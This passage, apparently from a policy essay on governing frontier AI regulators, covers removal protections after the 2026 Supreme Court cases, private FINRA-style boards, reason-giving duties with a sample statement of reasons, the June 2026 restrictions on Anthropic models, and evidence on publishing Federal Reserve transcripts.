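| Removal only for cause, such as misconduct | Threats of dismissal over a particular decision | Elected leaders must work with officials who oppose their policies |
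| A budget outside the annual vote | Legislators threatening to cut funds | The legislature loses its most regular hold over the body |
| A committee whose members have one vote each | Pressure on a single powerful head | Decisions take longer, and voters have no one person to blame |

Staggered terms protect a body more when they are longer. If a body has n seats and terms of T years, a president in office for t years fills about n × t/T seats as terms run out. The US Federal Reserve has seven governors on 14-year terms, so a president fills about 7 × 4/14 = 2 seats in four years and would need a second term to appoint a majority. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has five members on seven-year terms, so a president fills about three seats, a majority, in four years. Many officials leave early, which lets presidents fill seats faster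 at both bodies.

Committees help because a politician has to win over more people. Suppose a president presses officials to release a model, and each official has a 30% chance of giving in. A single head gives in 30% of the time, but a majority of a nine-member committee gives in only about 10% of the time if the members decide independently. If the president can threaten their jobs and each has a 60% chance of giving in, the committee gives in about 73% of the time, compared with 60% for a single head. Committee members therefore need some protection against dismissal for the committee to be much use, and in the United States they have largely lost it.

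### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed a president to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these and wrote that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection. Congress had since based dozens of independent commissions on that decision.

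The US Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (29 June 2026), overturning its 1935 decision. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president. Officials who use that power must therefore answer to the president, so that the president can answer for them to the voters and people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire" when officials use it badly. Roberts added that protecting an agency from the president does not take it out of politics, because it often becomes more dependent on Congress.

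Roberts considered the FTC's work plainly executive. The agency makes binding rules, enforces them in its own hearings and sues companies in federal court. A federal body that declared AI models too dangerous and restricted them would do much the same work.

Tucker also worries about officials whom voters cannot remove, but presidential control is an imprecise remedy. Voters choose a president based on many issues, and AI ranks low among them, so a president could order an agency to relax a capability line without expecting to lose many votes.

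Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about the result. Congress had given these agencies wide powers to make rules and judge cases, perhaps only because it expected them to be independent, and the president now controls all of them. A company out of favour might survive one agency's investigation and then face another agency's rule. Congress would also find the powers hard to take back, since the president could veto the attempt. The same risks would apply to a new AI regulator, particularly if the president already had several other ways to pressure AI companies.

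Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She pointed out that elected Congresses and presidents had created such agencies for well over a century because they believed some decisions should not depend only on who is in office. In her view, the Constitution leaves that choice to them. This is a democratic argument too, and a fairly strong one, because it rests on the right of voters' representatives to give up some control.

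### *Trump v. Cook*

On the same day, the US Supreme Court voted five to four to keep the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve. In August 2025 Trump had tried to dismiss one of them, Lisa Cook, saying that she may have made false statements on mortgage agreements. No president had done this before in the central bank's 111-year history. *Trump v. Cook* (2026) left her in office while her lawsuit continued, without deciding whether the allegations were true or would justify dismissal.

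Roberts, writing again for the majority, held that the president must explain the evidence to a governor and allow a response before any dismissal, and that courts can review the decision. "Cause" has to mean unfitness for the job. If any alleged misstep were enough, governors would know the president could use one as a pretext to dismiss them, and this would influence their votes.

The majority upheld the protection itself mainly on historical grounds. Congress chartered national banks in 1791 and 1816 and kept both out of the president's control, and the majority saw the Federal Reserve as their successor. The majority added in a footnote that its ruling does not imply that Congress could give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy. Congress therefore can't count on protecting an AI regulator by placing it inside the central bank.

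Justice Clarence Thomas would have let Trump dismiss Cook and thought that, if the justices had to decide the point, the protection was invalid under *Slaughter*. Justices Samuel Alito and Gorsuch objected to issuing such a broad opinion so early in the case. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

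Barrett has a point. If voters need to know whom to fire for bad regulation, they presumably need to know whom to fire for high inflation. The majority mentioned the harm that political control of money can do, but it distinguished the Federal Reserve by its historical predecessors. An AI regulator could have just as good a case for commitment and still lose, because the founders created nothing like it.

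### What an American AI body can still have

*Slaughter* concerns the federal executive, so it does not stop the European Union, Britain or an American state from protecting its own regulators. A federal body has fewer options, but Congress could still partly protect it.

A body that only tests models and publishes the results has the best chance of keeping secure tenure. The majority did not decide the status of offices without executive power, and it cited an earlier decision that contrasts enforcement with "investigative and informative" work. The protection would be less certain if the body's findings automatically triggered a ban, because its testers would then in effect decide what a company could sell.

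Congress can also set rules for how a commission votes. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a quorum, or a supermajority on a commission balanced between the parties. If three of five members belong to the president's party and a decision needs four votes, at least one member of the other party has to agree.

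But a president can now dismiss the members from the other party and leave their seats empty. National Law Review pointed out that the dismissals left the FTC with two commissioners, both from the president's party. A quorum of three would prevent a body reduced to two members from acting. For a body that draws capability lines, the effect of empty seats depends on the default in the statute. If developers need the body's permission to release a model, emptying its seats blocks every new model. If they can release unless it objects, a president who wants a model released can dismiss the members who would object. A legislature that fears political pressure for releases should therefore require permission, though this also lets a president block the whole industry's releases by appointing nobody.

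Putting the power in a private body is the remaining option, and the FINRA-style plans of 2026 would do this.

### Protection from the companies

Regulatory capture can happen without bribery, because officials may depend on the companies they oversee for money, information, staff and future jobs. An industry body looks especially exposed to capture, and Thomas tries to protect it through who sits on its board, how it is funded and what powers the public agency that oversees it has.

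Independent governors, who have no material business relationship with any member company, would outnumber industry governors by two or three. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Developers would elect the industry governors jointly, so that no company had a seat of its own.

On a board of 12 public and 10 industry governors, industry wins a vote if two public governors side with it. Nguyen and colleagues also report concerns about "composition drift", in which the public governors' conflicts of interest change over time and the board loses sight of public priorities.

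Thomas's method of choosing independent governors has another weakness, because a candidate would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones. This should produce governors whom the companies respect, but it also lets the companies reject anyone who seems likely to be tough. They could even win control by rejecting everyone. With five-year terms, two or three of the 12 independent seats would fall vacant each year, and once three were empty, industry's ten governors would outnumber the nine remaining independents. Requiring governors to stay until their successors arrive would prevent this, but industry could then keep a compliant governor in place by rejecting every successor.

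Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to how credit-rating agencies earn income. A company that sells bonds pays an agency to rate them, so an agency with strict standards risks losing the customer to a rival. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

Thomas would instead charge the companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. The statute would set a minimum and a maximum for the levy, as a percentage of spending on computing. If customers spent $200 billion a year, a levy of 0.05% would raise $100 million, more than the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress thought CAISI needed. Thomas expects a good AI engineer to cost roughly $1 million a year, so the levy would pay for at most 100.

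The levy avoids the worst feature of the credit rating system, because a developer could not take its business to a more lenient body or refuse to pay. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon both sell computing power and develop AI models, so some of the largest contributors would be companies with a stake in the rules. The public agency would also approve the budget, so an unfriendly administration could keep it at the legal minimum.

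Nguyen and colleagues want a stricter separation. The AI industry would fund shared testing tools but not the work of deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean. They would also tie multiyear funding to access to the companies' models, including unreleased ones, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. Neutral money for the standards is hard to find. If it comes from Congress, the people who write them again depend on its annual vote.

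**Expertise.** The people who know most about testing advanced models increasingly work for the companies that build them. Thomas would let companies lend staff to the committees that draft the rules, but would keep enforcement staff separate. Someone who expects to return to a developer next year may well write a rule acceptable to that developer. Nguyen and colleagues would make evaluation a profession, with stable careers, scholarships in return for service, and rules on conflicts of interest. This would take years, but a new body would need staff immediately.

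The public agency that supervises an industry body could approve or veto each rule the body writes. It could also demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and impose its own if the response was inadequate. These powers guard against the body writing one weak set of rules and stopping there, but only if the agency has the expertise to recognize a weak rule.

Thomas responds to the charge of regulatory capture by arguing that every regulatory scheme faces it. In his earlier article, *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, he argues that technology companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying, and that an industry body would replace this with a public process in which outsiders have a formal role. He also expects developers to want their rivals examined, because each rule costs some companies more than others.

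The argument about rivals holds for rules that burden companies unequally, but not for rules that are too lax for everyone or that keep newcomers out. Companies would probably keep lobbying in private even if they had a public forum.

Like Steele, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* favors public oversight. It argues that only direct supervision by public officials with wide discretion can both limit the risks and preserve the benefits. After *Slaughter*, though, the president could probably fire the heads of such a federal supervisor at will. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a public regulator most of the other advantages of a private body, but expects that it would not do so in practice.

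### A private board's distance from voters

Under Thomas's plan, only the board could remove its members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years. He calls this the strongest protection from partisan swings that remains after *Slaughter*.

It would also leave the board further from voters than the Federal Reserve, whose governors are nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Once the private board's first members were in place, sitting governors and the industry would choose the people meant to represent the public. Elected politicians would have indirect influence through the supervising agency, which could veto candidates and rules, but they could not appoint anyone to the board. FINRA is an example. InvestmentNews' *Bipartisan lawmakers bash Finra* (2023) describes a hearing at which a Republican subcommittee chair called it both too powerful and too timid,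 yet neither Congress nor the president appoints its governors.

Courts may not allow this much distance from politicians. Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA itself is unconstitutional because it enforces federal law without officers appointed as the Constitution requires. His employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, made the same argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. If the courts agreed, Congress would have to require that the board's members be appointed as government officers, and the president could then probably dismiss them under *Slaughter*.

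In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, Frazier (2026) expects the private body to lose its independence more gradually. In 1934 Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, with the SEC able to step in if needed. In 1975 it gave the SEC much more power to review and change their rules. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track process to expel a firm before the SEC reviewed the case. The more a private body can do to a company, the more government control courts and legislators demand, and those controls bring back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

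Frazier proposes that several specialized private bodies do the testing, each under a different federal agency, and that public officials make any decision to suspend a model or exclude a company. He admits that developers might shop around for the most lenient body, which would bring back the problem with credit ratings. His division would also protect the private testers from the president while letting the president immediately dismiss the officials who must hold back a valuable model, even though the argument from commitment applies most strongly to those officials.

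## Requiring reasons for each decision

Officials with secure jobs can still make arbitrary decisions, and since *Slaughter* many American regulators no longer have secure jobs. Requiring officials to give reasons helps in either case, because other people can then contest their decisions and expose mistakes. Some lawyers and philosophers think this requirement is also part of what gives unelected officials the right to rule.

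### Why reasons might make power legitimate

Courts usually defend the duty to give reasons on practical grounds. Judges can't tell whether officials obeyed the law without knowing why they acted, and the people affected can't tell whether it is worth suing. Mashaw (2007), in *Reasoned Administration*, accepts this but thinks the more basic problem is that officials who give orders without reasons treat people as objects rather than as citizens capable of judging an explanation. When officials do explain an order, someone who dislikes it can at least recognize it as a rational attempt to serve a public purpose.

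Mashaw also argues, following the sociologist Max Weber, that bureaucrats claim power because they have specialized knowledge, and that their explanations are the only evidence that they have used it. For an AI regulator, this is probably a stronger argument than respect for citizens, which is a reason for politicians to explain themselves too. Experts can justify their power only by their knowledge, since they have no election to point to.

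The philosopher Philip Pettit gives the public a more active part. *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (Pettit, 2004) treats democracy as a way of giving power to public reasons, not to a collective will. Voters act as authors when they elect a government that takes up their concerns. They also need to act as editors by challenging particular decisions that don't serve their shared interests, which requires stated reasons, a way to object and an impartial forum. *Depoliticizing Democracy* (Pettit, 2004) argues that taking some decisions away from politicians can improve public deliberation, and remains democratic if people can contest the results. In practice, most of those challenging an AI regulator's decisions would be AI companies, since few others can pay lawyers and scientists to find flaws in a technical report.

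The philosopher Henry Richardson argues in his 2002 book *Democratic Autonomy* that agencies cannot avoid reasoning about ends as well as means. For example, an agency that must protect health with an "adequate margin of safety" has to work out what that aim requires. Richardson wants officials to do this openly and with the public, because otherwise they will impose their own ends. Emerson (2015) finds a similar view among the Progressives who first championed American agencies. They expected administrators to settle important value questions in consultation with the people affected.

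Tucker would leave the big value questions to legislators. The two positions are compatible if legislators decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and the agency explains the remaining, smaller judgments.

The most practical version comes from health care, where committees decide which treatments to fund. Daniels and Sabin, a philosopher and a psychiatrist, start from the premise that people find it easier to agree on fair processes than on principles, as *Does accountability for reasonableness work* explains. Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, set four conditions:

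- *Publicity*: the committee publishes the grounds for its decisions.
- *Relevance*: the grounds are ones that the people affected can agree are relevant.
- *Revision*: the committee can change a decision in light of new evidence and arguments.
- *Enforcement*: someone makes sure that the committee meets the other three conditions.

The framework influenced NICE, the body that recommends treatments for England's National Health Service. NICE publishes draft recommendations for comment, explains its final ones, and lets companies and patient groups appeal to a panel.

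The relevance condition is the hardest to apply to AI, because people disagree about whether national competitiveness is a relevant reason to release a risky model. Staszewski (2009), in *Reason-Giving and Accountability*, asks for explanations that free and equal citizens with very different interests could reasonably accept. This standard rules out favouring a friendly company but does not settle the argument about competitiveness. Legislators can settle it by listing the grounds that a regulator may not consider.

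### Can good reasons replace consent?

Matthews (2019) sets out the conventional view that public power in a democracy is legitimate only if people can trace it back to themselves through elections. A good explanation for a decision doesn't provide that connection. Similarly, a surgeon who operates without permission does wrong even if the operation was the best treatment available and the surgeon can explain why.

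Mashaw replies that elections connect voters to administrative decisions only weakly. Voters choose representatives for many reasons, and those representatives leave administrators enormous discretion, so nobody can realistically describe each administrative decision as the will of the people. If consent were the only source of legitimacy, nearly everything that judges and administrators decide would be illegitimate. In *Reasoned Administration and Democratic Legitimacy*, Mashaw (2018) goes further and argues that reasoned administration is truer to democratic values than lawmaking by legislatures.

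That claim seems too strong. Legislators can trade votes without explaining themselves, but voters can remove them. The reply also does not refute Samuelson's position, since a critic can accept that much administration is illegitimate and ask for less of it.

Trials show that people can also accept a decision given without reasons. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* points out that people can accept a "not guilty" verdict as legitimate even if they think it is wrong. English and American juries give no reasons for their verdicts, which people accept largely because the jurors are ordinary citizens who followed a procedure set by law. Experts on an AI regulator are not a cross-section of the public, so they need to give reasons more than a jury does.

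Reasons therefore work best as an addition to a mandate. The legislature consents to the aim, and officials explain how each decision serves it. Tucker similarly writes in The Regulatory Review that legal checks are necessary but that judges cannot cure a democratic deficit.

### What the law requires

The US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires only that agencies give a "concise general statement" of a new rule's basis and purpose. But it also requires courts to set aside arbitrary decisions, and since the late 1960s judges have used this provision to demand much fuller explanations.

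In the leading case, *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court reviewed the Reagan administration's decision to cancel a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The administration argued that most manufacturers would choose belts that people could detach, so the rule might save few lives. The Court replied that this was no reason to give up on airbags. The agency had never discussed requiring airbags alone, so it had "submitted no reasons at all" (quoted in Mashaw). The justices sent the question back without deciding whether airbags were worth the cost, and the next year the government issued a new rule that phased in automatic protection.

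In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court was more demanding. The Environmental Protection Agency had designed a plan to reduce ozone pollution that drifts between states. The plan covered 23 states, but lower courts then blocked decisions it depended on for 12 of them, which accounted for over 70% of the emissions it addressed. The Supreme Court suspended the plan by five votes to four because the majority thought the agency had probably failed to answer commenters who asked whether the same pollution controls would make sense with fewer states.

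Justice Barrett, dissenting, doubted that anyone had raised this objection clearly or that the agency's method depended on the number of states. The majority opinion, as first published, confused nitrogen oxides, the pollutants in question, with nitrous oxide, or laughing gas. The mistake did not affect the result, but judges would face harder science in a case about biological tests of AI models. After this case, regulators should explain whether a decision still holds if one of its assumptions fails.

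Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires every EU legal act to state its reasons. Courts can annul an act for inadequate reasons, but as Mashaw explains, they do not expect officials to discuss every point. The reasons have to be full enough for the people affected to decide whether to sue, and for a court to check that the act is legal. This duty would apply if the European Commission designated an AI model as posing systemic risk. The AI Act also requires reasons from developers, who can ask for a reassessment after six months if they offer "objective, detailed and new reasons".

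The Bank of England governor's open letters explaining high inflation show that a duty to give reasons can work without a court. Between February 2010 and February 2012, inflation stayed so high that the governor, Mervyn King, had to write every three months. He blamed higher sales tax, energy prices and the earlier fall in the pound, and predicted that inflation would come down as these effects faded. Inflation did come down, and anyone could compare the letters with the figures. Catastrophic AI risk has no such figures to trigger a letter, so an AI regulator needs a duty to explain each decision.

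### How closely courts should look

In a table in his lecture, Tucker proposes that courts examine an independent agency's decision more closely if the agency's design breaches his principles or the decision affects basic rights.

| | The agency meets the principles | The agency falls short of them |
|---|---|---|
| No basic rights at stake | Was the decision not unreasonable? | Was it clearly reasonable? |
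| Basic rights at stake | Was it proportionate? | Was it proportionate, and was it right on the merits? |

A proportionate decision restricts people no more than its purpose requires. If a body with a clear mandate delayed an AI model for two months, courts might review the decision only lightly. But if it banned a developer from publishing a model's code, the developer could claim a right to free speech, and a court would examine the ban more closely. If a body were told only to prevent "significant" risks, judges could end up deciding for themselves whether a model was too dangerous.

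This gives legislators an incentive to write clear mandates, because a vague one moves power to the courts. Vague mandates already do this to some extent in the United States, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. The weakness of Tucker's scheme is that voters can't remove most judges either. When a poorly designed agency makes a decision about basic rights, full review on the merits replaces the judgment of one group of unelected officials with that of another group that knows less about the subject.

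Review can also be one-sided. In a 1985 case, prisoners facing execution asked the US Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs for lethal injections, arguing that the agency had approved the drugs for medical purposes but not for executions. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review a decision not to enforce the law. Mashaw objects that people who would benefit from regulation often have no right to reasons when officials do nothing. An AI developer could challenge an order to hold back its model, but people endangered by the model might have no way to challenge its release. A statute should therefore require published reasons for clearing a model as well as for stopping it.

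### What a good statement contains

A statement of reasons is useful if an informed critic can find the step they disagree with. For a capability line, it needs seven parts:

- the *evidence*, including results that point the other way;
- the *method* that connects the evidence to the decision;
- the *values* used, such as the risk tolerance, and who chose them;
- the *alternatives* that officials rejected, and why;
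- *answers* to the main objections;
- *dissents* by members of the body;
- *what would change* the decision.

American courts mostly look for evidence, method, alternatives and answers to objections. They are less likely to require an expert body to say where its value judgments came from, which matters most for democratic control. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether to complain to the scientists or to the legislature.

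Officials can formally comply with this duty without giving real reasons. One sign is boilerplate, such as "having considered all relevant factors, the Authority finds the risk unacceptable". A reader can test for this by putting another model's name into the statement. If the statement still makes sense, the officials have not explained their decision.

Another failure is to decide first and find the reasons later. In *Overton Park* (1971), the US Secretary of Transportation had approved a highway through a Memphis park without explaining why, then offered explanations in court. The Supreme Court called them "post hoc" rationalizations and sent the case back for a fuller inquiry. Reasons that appear only after a challenge, or that change from week to week, are a warning sign of this failure.

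False reasons are harder to catch if officials write them down when they make the decision. Mashaw notes that courts don't normally inquire into officials' thinking once they have given reasons, unless there are signs of bad faith. The Supreme Court found such signs in 2019. The Commerce Secretary said he had added a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights law, but documents showed that he had wanted the question first and then looked for a justification.

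### How much delay do reasons cause?

Officials who expect a lawsuit may spend years answering every conceivable objection. The US Government Accountability Office found that 58 workplace safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years to develop on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. Experts it interviewed blamed demanding court review, changing priorities and other procedures, so the figures don't show how much delay the courts caused.

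Other evidence suggests a smaller problem. Jason and Susan Yackee examined rules from the US Department of the Interior between 1950 and 1990 and found that it could still issue many rules fairly quickly. However, a study of published rules misses any that officials never proposed for fear of losing in court. Mashaw and David Harfst found in the 1980s that the car safety agency had responded to defeats in court by making fewer new rules and ordering more recalls, which were easier to defend. Burdensome requirements to explain general rules can therefore push officials towards case-by-case orders, which give companies less warning.

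Writing reasons need not take long. The Bank of England publishes minutes with each interest rate decision, eight times a year. Justice Thurgood Marshall said that "it is not burdensome to give reasons when reasons exist", though he was discussing a university's refusal to rehire a teacher, which is easier to explain than an air pollution plan. Most of the delay probably comes from preparing for litigation.

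An AI regulator could limit the delay caused by having to give reasons by issuing a short statement of them with an urgent order. The order would lapse after, say, 14 days unless the regulator published full reasons. Appeals would also have to be fast, because a two-month hold on a model would be over before an ordinary court case had properly begun.

### A model statement

This example uses the invented figures from earlier sections. Experts assume 50 attempted attacks a year, and the law limits the added risk from one model to 1 in 10,000 a year. Under the sample mandate, elected officials would adopt the line after reading this statement.

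> 1. *Decision.* The Authority recommends a line at an increase of ten percentage points in novices' success at the designated laboratory procedure.
> 2. *Evidence.* The Authority used three trials with 960 novices and estimates from seven experts. The hazardous details are in a restricted annex.
> 3. *Method.* The experts estimated the chance that a novice who can complete the procedure would carry out a successful attack. Their answers ranged from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 20,000, and the Authority used the median, 1 in 50,000. The lowest estimate would put the line at 40 points and the highest at 4.
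> 4. *Values.* The legislature set the risk limit. The Authority chose to use the median estimate.
> 5. *Alternatives.* A line at 4 points would have delayed five of the last ten models, compared with two for a line at 10 points. A line at 20 points would allow twice the legal risk.
> 6. *Objections.* Two developers argued that novices could learn as much from a search engine. The comparison group had search engines, so the trials measured only what the models added.
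> 7. *Dissent.* Two of the Authority's seven members would have used the most pessimistic estimate, because a model can't be withdrawn once people have downloaded it.
> 8. *What would change this.* The Authority will recommend a new line if the median estimate doubles or halves, or if success at the procedure no longer predicts the danger.

Item 3 keeps ten points from looking like a scientific finding. It shows elected officials that the experts' estimates allow a line anywhere from 4 to 40 points, and that the line is at ten because of the choice to use the median. If officials prefer more caution, they know which assumption to change.

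The US restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 had almost none of these parts, at least in public.

| Part | What the government provided in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Only verbal evidence, according to Anthropic |
| Method | No published standard |
| Values | No stated risk tolerance |
| Alternatives | No public discussion |
| Answers to objections | None published with the order |
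| Dissents | None published |
| What would change the decision | No published conditions |

The letter did cite legal grounds. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies them as a power to control emerging technologies and a rule against diversion to foreign military intelligence. The firm considers it unprecedented to use them for a worldwide licence requirement covering every foreign person. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes, hardly enough time to prepare a serious objection.

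American law did not require much more. The export control statute exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on giving reasons and from that Act's review for arbitrariness. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued anyway, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority.

Without a public explanation, outsiders could not tell what kind of danger the government had in mind. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes between testing whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do and testing only whether it has a sensitive capability. Anthropic's defence, that other models could find the same flaws, matters only under the first test. Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic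 said that nobody had raised this with the company.

The lack of stated conditions also made the reversal hard to interpret. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile. If the government had said in June what would change its mind, outsiders could have judged whether the danger had fallen or officials had given way.

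Urgency may explain the missing detail on the first day, but not afterwards. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) suggested that the department could publish guidance on the threat, how to remove it and whether other models might face similar restrictions. In November, the same department published a rule on foreign access to advanced chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect on publication, explained its purpose and gave the public 60 days to comment. Officials had more time to prepare it than they had in June, but it shows that they can explain a security measure without delaying it for public comment.

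Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress in July that the export limits on Anthropic's models were a step towards objective standards (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). The administration finished its voluntary framework for reviewing models in August, but the threshold that determines which models it covers is classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the framework itself was still not public.

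## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

Because the threshold in the American framework is classified, outsiders can't tell which models the government intends to review. One argument for secrecy is that a developer that knew the threshold could stop just short of it. But developers can't follow a rule they haven't seen, and the EU publishes its threshold. An AI regulator will have some real secrets, and it will be difficult to protect them without hiding everything else.

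### Five kinds of openness

*Transparency in Monetary Policy* (Walsh 2001) distinguishes between openness about a central bank's objectives, about its economic models and about its view of economic conditions. A fuller list for an AI regulator has five kinds of openness.

| Openness about | Example for a capability line | What an overseer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | The risk tolerance | Check that officials are pursuing the legislature's goal |
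| Data and models | Trial results, and the estimate linking a test score to an attack | Redo the calculation and challenge an assumption |
| Deliberation | Minutes or transcripts of meetings | See which objections members raised and whether anyone answered them |
| Decisions | Orders, votes and reasons | Contest an order, or compare the treatment of two companies |
| Errors | Missed dangers, false alarms and withdrawn findings | Decide how far to trust the next finding |

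Tucker wants enough transparency for the legislature to decide whether to keep, amend or repeal the regime. A body that disclosed none of its errors would fail that test, even if it published full transcripts of its meetings.

Openness about deliberation is the most disputed kind, because people may speak less freely if they know outsiders will read what they say. The best evidence comes from an accident at the US Federal Reserve.

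### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve's chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that typed transcripts had survived. He had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", but the Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay and later extended the policy to new meetings.

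Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, compared what members said at 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997, before and after the discovery. Greenspan usually proposed an interest rate, the others responded, and the committee voted. The votes alone show little of the disagreement, since Meade (2005) found in *The FOMC* that members disagreed aloud about 30% of the time but formally dissented only 7.5% of the time.

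After 1993, FOMC members became less likely to disagree with Greenspan aloud. Meade and Stasavage found this even after controlling for economic conditions and inflation forecasts, according to their column quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Did FOMC Transparency Lead to Overly Low Interest Rates?* (2008). They also reported on VoxEU that prepared statements had partly replaced interruptions and off-the-cuff remarks.

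*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) estimates the size of the effect using meetings from 1970 to 2008. Before the change, governors' recommendations differed from the chair's about 29% of the time. Controlling for economic forecasts, the rate was about ten percentage points lower afterwards, while the regional presidents' rate fell much less.

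Comparisons of before and after can mislead, however. In a blog post for LSE (2017), Woolley and Gardner measured the share of sentences containing words that indicate reasoning, such as terms for weighing evidence. The share rose from 14.3% before 1993 to 18.6% afterwards, but the rise began in 1987, when Greenspan became chairman, so it may not show that publication improved the debate.

In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018), Hansen, McMahon and Prat dealt with this problem by comparing members with each other. Newcomers have more reason than veterans to worry about their reputations, so publication should affect newcomers more, whereas a change in the economy affects everyone at the same meeting. The researchers followed the 19 members serving in late 1993 over the four years before and the four years after. They also separated the discussion of the economy, for which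 members prepare for weeks, from the discussion of policy, in which members respond to the chairman.

The table shows how newcomers' behaviour changed relative to that of colleagues with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve, as a percentage of the average before the change.

| Part of the meeting | Measure | Relative change for newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Numbers cited | +48% |
| Economy | Time spent on data | +24% |
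| Policy | Statements made | −34% |
| Policy | Questions asked | −52% |
| Policy | Estimated chance of not disagreeing | +3.5% |

Newcomers apparently prepared better and then took less part in the argument. Hansen and colleagues found no similar pattern when they pretended the change had happened in 1990. The evidence that newcomers suppressed disagreement is weaker than the evidence that they spoke up less often. The last figure in the table is small, and it comes from an algorithm's estimate of the topics members discussed. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade and Stasavage's coding of disagreement, the difference between newcomers and veterans was not statistically significant.

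To compare the good and bad effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how well each member's topics predicted what others discussed later. After 1993, newcomers had more influence on others, including Greenspan, so better preparation seems to have outweighed conformity. But an influential member can still be wrong, and the researchers do not claim that interest rate decisions improved.

Iaryczower and colleagues tried to estimate that directly, using a model of what members knew and wanted. They conclude that publication made correct recommendations more likely overall, improving results in recessions but worsening them in booms. The model treats each recommendation as either right or wrong and weighs errors in booms and recessions equally. A public that cared more about inflation might prefer the old secrecy.

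### Debate that moves elsewhere

Members can also avoid publication by settling their differences before the meeting. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, model a committee of three experts who want the public to think them competent. Competent people tend to reach the same answer, so open disagreement makes everyone look worse. If the committee has to publish its debates, members debate informally beforehand and show no disagreement at the formal meeting. Publication achieves nothing when all of them attend the informal meeting, and when some are left out, the decision uses less information than if the formal meeting had stayed secret.

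The Federal Reserve shows signs of this. Laurence Meyer, a governor in the late 1990s, recalled that Greenspan visited each governor's office in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Figures from Calomiris (2020) imply that only four of the 208 dissenting votes governors cast between 1957 and 2013 came after 1993. Calomiris thinks members now negotiate embarrassing disagreements elsewhere, though Greenspan's dominance may also explain part of the fall in dissents. Informal meetings cannot explain everything Hansen and colleagues found, because their results were stronger for the regional presidents, whom Greenspan did not visit in this way.

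### Votes, minutes and transcripts

Publishing votes does not have to suppress dissent. Members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee dissented in about 17% of votes in the years after mid-1998, according to Meade, and three of the nine opposed buying more government bonds in August 2016. The Bank expects members to make their own judgments, while the Federal Reserve has a strong habit of consensus.

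The Bank also publishes transcripts without recording every exchange. Its committee had come to argue freely on the first day of a meeting and read prepared explanations on the second. After a 2014 review by Kevin Warsh, a former Federal Reserve governor, the Bank decided to publish only the second day's transcript, with an eight-year delay. Schonhardt-Bailey (2014), in *Why Too Much Transparency is a Bad Thing*, called the review a novel approach to the conflict between openness and genuine debate. Hansen and colleagues also favour the split, because scrutiny improves prepared statements but harms free discussion.

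An AI regulator could publish votes and signed reasons with each decision and, a few weeks later, minutes that summarize the arguments without naming speakers. It could publish transcripts of formal statements after two years, when many of the officials would still be in office to answer for what they had said. Eight years would be too long, because the models would be obsolete and most of the officials gone. The shorter delay might make officials more guarded, which is a reason to leave the free discussion before the formal statements out of the transcript.

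### "Trust us"

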